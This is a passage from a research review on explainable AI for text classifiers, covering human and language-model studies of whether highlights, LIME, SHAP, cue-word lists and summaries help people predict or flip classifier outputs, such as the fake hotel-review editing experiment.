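|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even with perfect highlights, many participants' accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, and only about a quarter could name the peaks and valleys. Some predicted accurately but described a different pattern, such as a trend. They may have known the rule without being able to describe it, or they may have used a different pattern that often gave the same answer. In either case, a researcher who saw only their predictions would have concluded that they held a belief they did not state.

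Highlights that were 70% correct were not clearly more useful than those that were 55% correct, and it was uncertain whether highlights that were 85% correct were less useful than fully correct ones. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their own accuracy only when the highlights were entirely correct. These percentages don't apply to LIME or SHAP, because a highlight on a line graph is simpler than a set of word scores.

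### Recent tests with language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Hase and Bansal's experiment with lay users and a text classifier. The closest recent work with people concerns language models that explain their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation of the first answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

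The volunteers' comments help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but misled people when they contained a convincing detail that did not decide the answer. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

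Explanations that look like a record of the model's reasoning can mislead people too. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered multiple-choice questions about which parts of a model's written reasoning caused other parts. They were right 29% of the time, just above chance, and nobody scored as high as 50%.

Explanations help more when a language model, rather than a person, makes the predictions. In the GPT-4 study, they raised a strong model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and a weaker model's by about 31. The encouraging findings in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also come from models predicting other models. But in the GPT-4 study, the model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so these results are poor evidence about what people learn from explanations.

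Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a further problem with these substitutes in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations such as LIME. Each classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a model that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, models that knew only the task and the names of the labels scored above 0.7. To do that, they had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

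$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

Hase and Bansal's third control is therefore weaker than it looks, because a reader and a classifier can misjudge the same difficult texts. Such shared errors may partly explain why the study's participants scored 63% on text before they saw any explanation.

Explanations added only a little to the language models' scores. For a classifier that sorts biographies by profession, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another used "Scholarship" and "Professor". On dentist, physician and surgeon, both methods led to the same average score, 0.712.

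Replacing the label names with "Class_0" and "Class_1" stops a model from predicting the classifier's answers by doing the task itself, but explanations can then reveal which label is which. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only named the class, for instance by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". It scored higher than every real concept-based method, although it contained no information about how the classifier decides. With ordinary labels, explanations helped most when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger, annoyance and neutral, and knowing the task was not enough.

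## Whether summaries teach more than highlighted texts

Readers of highlighted reviews have to work out for themselves which words matter in general, and Zhou and colleagues' simulated readers often got this wrong after a few texts. A summary gives them this information directly, so it could teach them more about a classifier if it is accurate and they can remember it. The best evidence comes from the hotel-review experiment in which Arora and colleagues introduced the editing task.

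### The hotel-review experiment

Arora and colleagues trained a logistic regression model and a BERT model on Ott and colleagues' collection of genuine and fake reviews. The logistic regression model was 87.8% accurate and the BERT model was 89.8% accurate. The researchers chose this task partly because they expected participants to have few firm ideas about fake reviews that could interfere with what they learned.

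The participants were 173 crowd workers in the United States, in seven groups of about 25. Two groups worked with the logistic regression. One of them saw no explanations, and the other saw words highlighted according to the model's own weights. The other five groups worked with BERT and saw one of the following:

- no explanations
- LIME
- integrated gradients
- highlights from a linear model that imitated BERT
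- the same highlights plus a list of 40 cue words

Each worker spent about 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. They earned $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess of the model's output and 20 cents for each review whose label they flipped.

Workers guessed each review's label before any highlights appeared, and then edited the review. In one example, the model classifies a complaint as fake, and the words "My" and "family" are highlighted. A worker changes "The rooms looked nice" to "The rooms were nice", and the model's confidence drops by only 1.3 points, to 96.8%. The worker can conclude that "looked" hardly matters and try "My family" next. The test reviews had no explanations, but the confidence still updated as workers typed.

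The cue words were the 20 with the largest weights for each label in the linear "student" that Arora and colleagues had trained to reproduce BERT's answers, without using the true labels. The same weights determined the highlights, so a word had the same importance in every review. So even without the list, the student's highlights were a kind of summary, shown one review at a time.

The student's 88.2% agreement with BERT is hard to judge, because the reviews came from TripAdvisor and most were presumably genuine. If BERT labelled 80% of them "genuine", a student that always predicted "genuine" would agree with it 80% of the time. The editing results are better evidence that the student found words BERT relies on, because workers' edits had to change BERT's own output.

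### Better editing without better prediction

| Model and explanation | Outputs guessed correctly | Reviews flipped, training | Reviews flipped, test | Average drop in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT, student's highlights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
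| BERT, student's highlights and cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression, own weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |

At test, workers who had seen the cue words flipped two and a half times as many of BERT's labels as workers who had seen no explanations. Arora and colleagues estimated the size of each effect with the regression

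$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{treatment}} + \alpha_{\text{cohort}}$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $\beta_0$ is the level without explanations, and $\beta_{\text{treatment}}$ is the effect of an explanation. The last term, $\alpha_{\text{cohort}}$, adjusts for the worker's cohort, since each of the five cohorts had different test reviews. The student's highlights and cue words together raised the share of flipped labels by 18.7 percentage points (95% interval 10.8 to 26.6). Each worker edited ten test reviews, but the regression has no term for the individual worker, so the interval may be too narrow, though the effect is large enough that this probably doesn't matter.

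The evidence that the student's highlights help on their own is weaker. Arora and colleagues write that these highlights helped at test, but the gain in flipped labels was 7.3 points, with an interval that includes zero (−0.8 to 15.4). LIME and integrated gradients made no significant difference at test. The researchers do not report a test directly comparing the highlights with and without the list, but the list probably did add something, because the two estimates differ by about 11 points and the margins of error in the regression are about 8.

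No explanation significantly improved workers' guesses of the output. These scores combine training and test reviews, so they include guesses made before workers had learned much. Even so, the group that was best at changing BERT's output was no better than the others at predicting it. That group had probably gained the partial knowledge that Arora and colleagues designed the editing task to detect.

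The logistic regression is a useful comparison because its highlights were exactly right. While the highlights were visible, workers flipped 36.7% of the labels, compared with 8.2% for workers without highlights. At test, this advantage almost disappeared. The drop in confidence was about three points larger for workers who had seen the highlights. Arora and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05 for this difference in their text, but only below 0.1 in their table, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0. So there is little evidence that people remembered much from accurate highlights, even for the simplest kind of model. No group saw a word list for the logistic regression, so the experiment does not show whether a list would have helped with this model too.

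Workers paid attention to the highlights. In the LIME group, 67% of first substitutions fell on the top fifth of highlighted words, compared with 51% for integrated gradients, 47% for the student's highlights, and about 20% expected from random editing. Yet edits to the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than edits guided by the other methods. The LIME group's poor results therefore probably came from the highlights themselves rather than inattention.

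### Why the list may have helped

Unlike highlights, a list includes words that are not in the review. Suppose a review contains "Chicago", "husband" and "my", and the invented classifier from earlier gives it a score of 2.0, or a 0.88 probability of being fake. Highlights can mark only those three words. Deleting "Chicago" lowers the probability to 0.69. A worker who also knows from a list that "location" points to "genuine" can then add it somewhere harmless, which lowers the probability further to 0.48 and changes the label to "genuine".

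During the test, 18.2% of workers' insertions and 17.3% of their deletions contained a cue word. Arora and colleagues do not say how often workers who had never seen the list added or deleted the same words, so it is unclear how many of these edits were due to the list.

A list is also easier to remember. Workers saw two training reviews before each test review, so the 40 words were fresh in their minds. Because they worked online, some may have copied the list down, which would have been much harder with highlights scattered over 20 reviews. If many did, the result shows that people can use such a list, but not that they learned it.

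The experiment can't fully separate the effect of summaries from that of highlights, because no group saw the cue words alone or a list made from LIME scores. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) separated the two, but with language models instead of people. They asked GPT-4o-mini to predict the outputs of several text classifiers. Some prompts contained a summary of the concepts that mattered most for each label, and others also explained individual examples. When the prompts hid the label names, explanations clearly helped, but explaining individual examples did not seem to add anything to the summary. When the prompts used the real names, explanations made no detectable difference.

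The result with hidden names may have occurred only because the explanations gave the labels away, a problem Poché and colleagues found in their 2026 follow-up. In that study's tests with real names, explanations led to small gains with three of the four language models, most clearly for prompts with concepts, but Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse pattern.

### What successful edits show about beliefs

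The editing task checks people's edits against the model's actual output, which is an important advantage over comparing their answers with LIME or SHAP. Workers without explanations saw the same live feedback, so trial and error can't explain the whole effect of the cue words.

But nobody asked the workers which features they thought BERT used. A worker who tried three wrong words before finding a right one still got full credit for flipping the prediction, so the task detects useful true beliefs better than false ones. Qu and colleagues tested knowledge of features more directly by asking participants which sentiment a word like "problems" pointed to, although some participants could read the answer off a chart.

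*Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a similar task with tables of attributes instead of text. Participants may change only one attribute to get a different prediction, so their edits show more clearly which attribute they thought would matter. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Arora and colleagues' experiment with people and a text classifier.

### Rules and words that people remember

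Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, also used genuine and invented reviews of Chicago hotels and also tested knowledge. However, they tested whether people could tell which reviews were fake, not whether they could predict the classifier. Crowd workers went through a short tutorial and then judged 20 reviews without help. Some read six written guidelines from research on similar classifiers, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives and that genuine ones are more specific about space. Others studied ten reviews with highlights from a linear classifier. The researchers picked these reviews in one of three ways:

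- at random
- with submodular pick, to cover many important words
- with a method that repeated important words at intervals, as in spaced learning

A fifth group had both guidelines and spaced examples, and a sixth had no tutorial. Each group had 80 people.

After a tutorial, people were right about 60% of the time, while the classifier was right 86% of the time. Only the summary guidelines and the random examples led to significantly better results than having no tutorial, and the tutorials did not differ significantly from one another. The guidelines therefore did not clearly teach more than the highlighted examples, and choosing the examples carefully didn't help either. However, 90% of the people given both guidelines and examples called their tutorial useful, compared with 74% across all five tutorials.

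Lai and colleagues also interviewed 16 engineering students, who gave a reason for every judgement. All eight who had read the guidelines remembered a few rules and applied them. Of the 12 who had seen examples, seven relied on memorised words or matched patterns. One said, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were puzzled about why some words were highlighted and made up reasons to help themselves remember. Another student came to believe that nobody would bother to write a fake review longer than five lines.

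These are close to the stated features that the editing experiment lacks, although the researchers didn't compare them with the classifier. The student who recited "husband" and "Chicago" was probably describing the classifier more accurately than one who said a review lacked detail. A bag-of-words classifier can't recognise detail, only words like "small" and "bathroom" that tend to accompany it. Word lists give people a better idea than guidelines do of what the classifier responds to, though guidelines may teach them more about what fake reviews are like.

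In a later experiment, another 480 people judged reviews, and highlights on those reviews helped most when they came from the linear classifier. Highlights from BERT helped less, although BERT was more accurate. People had also done better with explanations based on a linear model in the editing experiment, but there they were predicting BERT's output, not judging the reviews themselves.

### Summaries that people prefer

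Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, compared summaries with local explanations of a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. They considered testing people's understanding of the classifier but decided that it would be too hard to compare across methods. Instead, they measured satisfaction, trust and how long people took to judge a review's sentiment. The 42 participants rated four explanations of one review from 1 to 5 and chose the one they trusted most for another. The last column shows how often the two summaries agreed with the classifier, depending on how many words they could use:

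| Explanation | Satisfaction | Most trusted (of 39) | Agreement with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights from an imitating logistic regression (summary) | 3.04 | 27 | 99–100% |
| Rules from an imitating decision tree (summary) | 2.96 | 9 | 76–88% |
| Words that nearly guarantee the output (Anchors) | 2.62 | 1 | – |
| LIME | 2.55 | 2 | – |

People were somewhat more satisfied with the summaries, but they rated the decision tree almost as highly as the logistic regression, even though the tree imitated the classifier much less accurately. Cesarini and colleagues suggest that people like summaries because the words in them fit common sense. For example, participants said they trusted explanations whose words were "really related to the movie". People who judge summaries by plausibility would rate one lower for including a strange word like "my", even if the classifier used it.

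The explanations ranked differently on speed. Anchors seemed to shorten response times the most, although people were not especially satisfied with them. But participants were deciding for themselves whether a review was positive, and some may have answered faster because they took the explanation as a hint. None of these measures shows whether summaries give people more accurate beliefs about a classifier. High ratings for prose explanations written by language models don't show this either.

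### More than one correct summary

A summary can also mislead people by making a classifier look simpler than it is. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) examined the ranking that SHAP's software produces by default, which orders features by their average absolute SHAP value over all the training data. All ten developers in a preliminary study used such rankings in their work.

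The researchers also ranked features by the range of their SHAP values, by that range without the most extreme 5% at each end, and by how often each feature was among the three most important for a prediction. They used tables of data about people, not text. In a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, investment losses ranked eighth by the average but second by the full range, because a few people had very large losses. Investment gains ranked third by the average but were among the top three features for only 20% of people.

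Seven of the developers looked at the default ranking and then at all four rankings. With only the default, they tended to describe the model by its top three to five features. After seeing all four, they became less certain. One was "a little hesitant" and did not know which chart to trust, while another said the charts had widened their "confidence intervals" for each feature's importance. Five of the seven looked into cases where the rankings disagreed, and one traced a disagreement about investment gains to outliers in the data. Okeson and colleagues regard the added doubt as an improvement, and it may well be one, but they did not score anyone's description of the model. Participants also saw the rankings in the same order, so some of the doubt could have come from a second look at the model.

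The same problem arises with word lists. For a word that is either present or absent in a bag-of-words logistic regression, the range of its SHAP values equals the size of its weight $w$. If the word occurs in a share $p$ of reviews, the average size of its SHAP value is

$$2p(1-p)\,|w|$$

The invented hotel-review classifier can serve as an example, with "Chicago" in 60% of reviews, "husband" in 10% and "my" in 50%:

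| Word | Weight, or range of SHAP values | Average size of SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| husband | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| my | 0.6 | 0.30 |

"Husband" ranks above "my" by weight but below it by average, and both rankings are correct. Arora and colleagues chose their cue words by weight, which suits an editing task because the weight determines how much the score changes when someone deletes the word. The average is more useful for finding which words affect the most reviews. A user who says that "my" matters more than "husband" is right only if the researcher ranks words by average.
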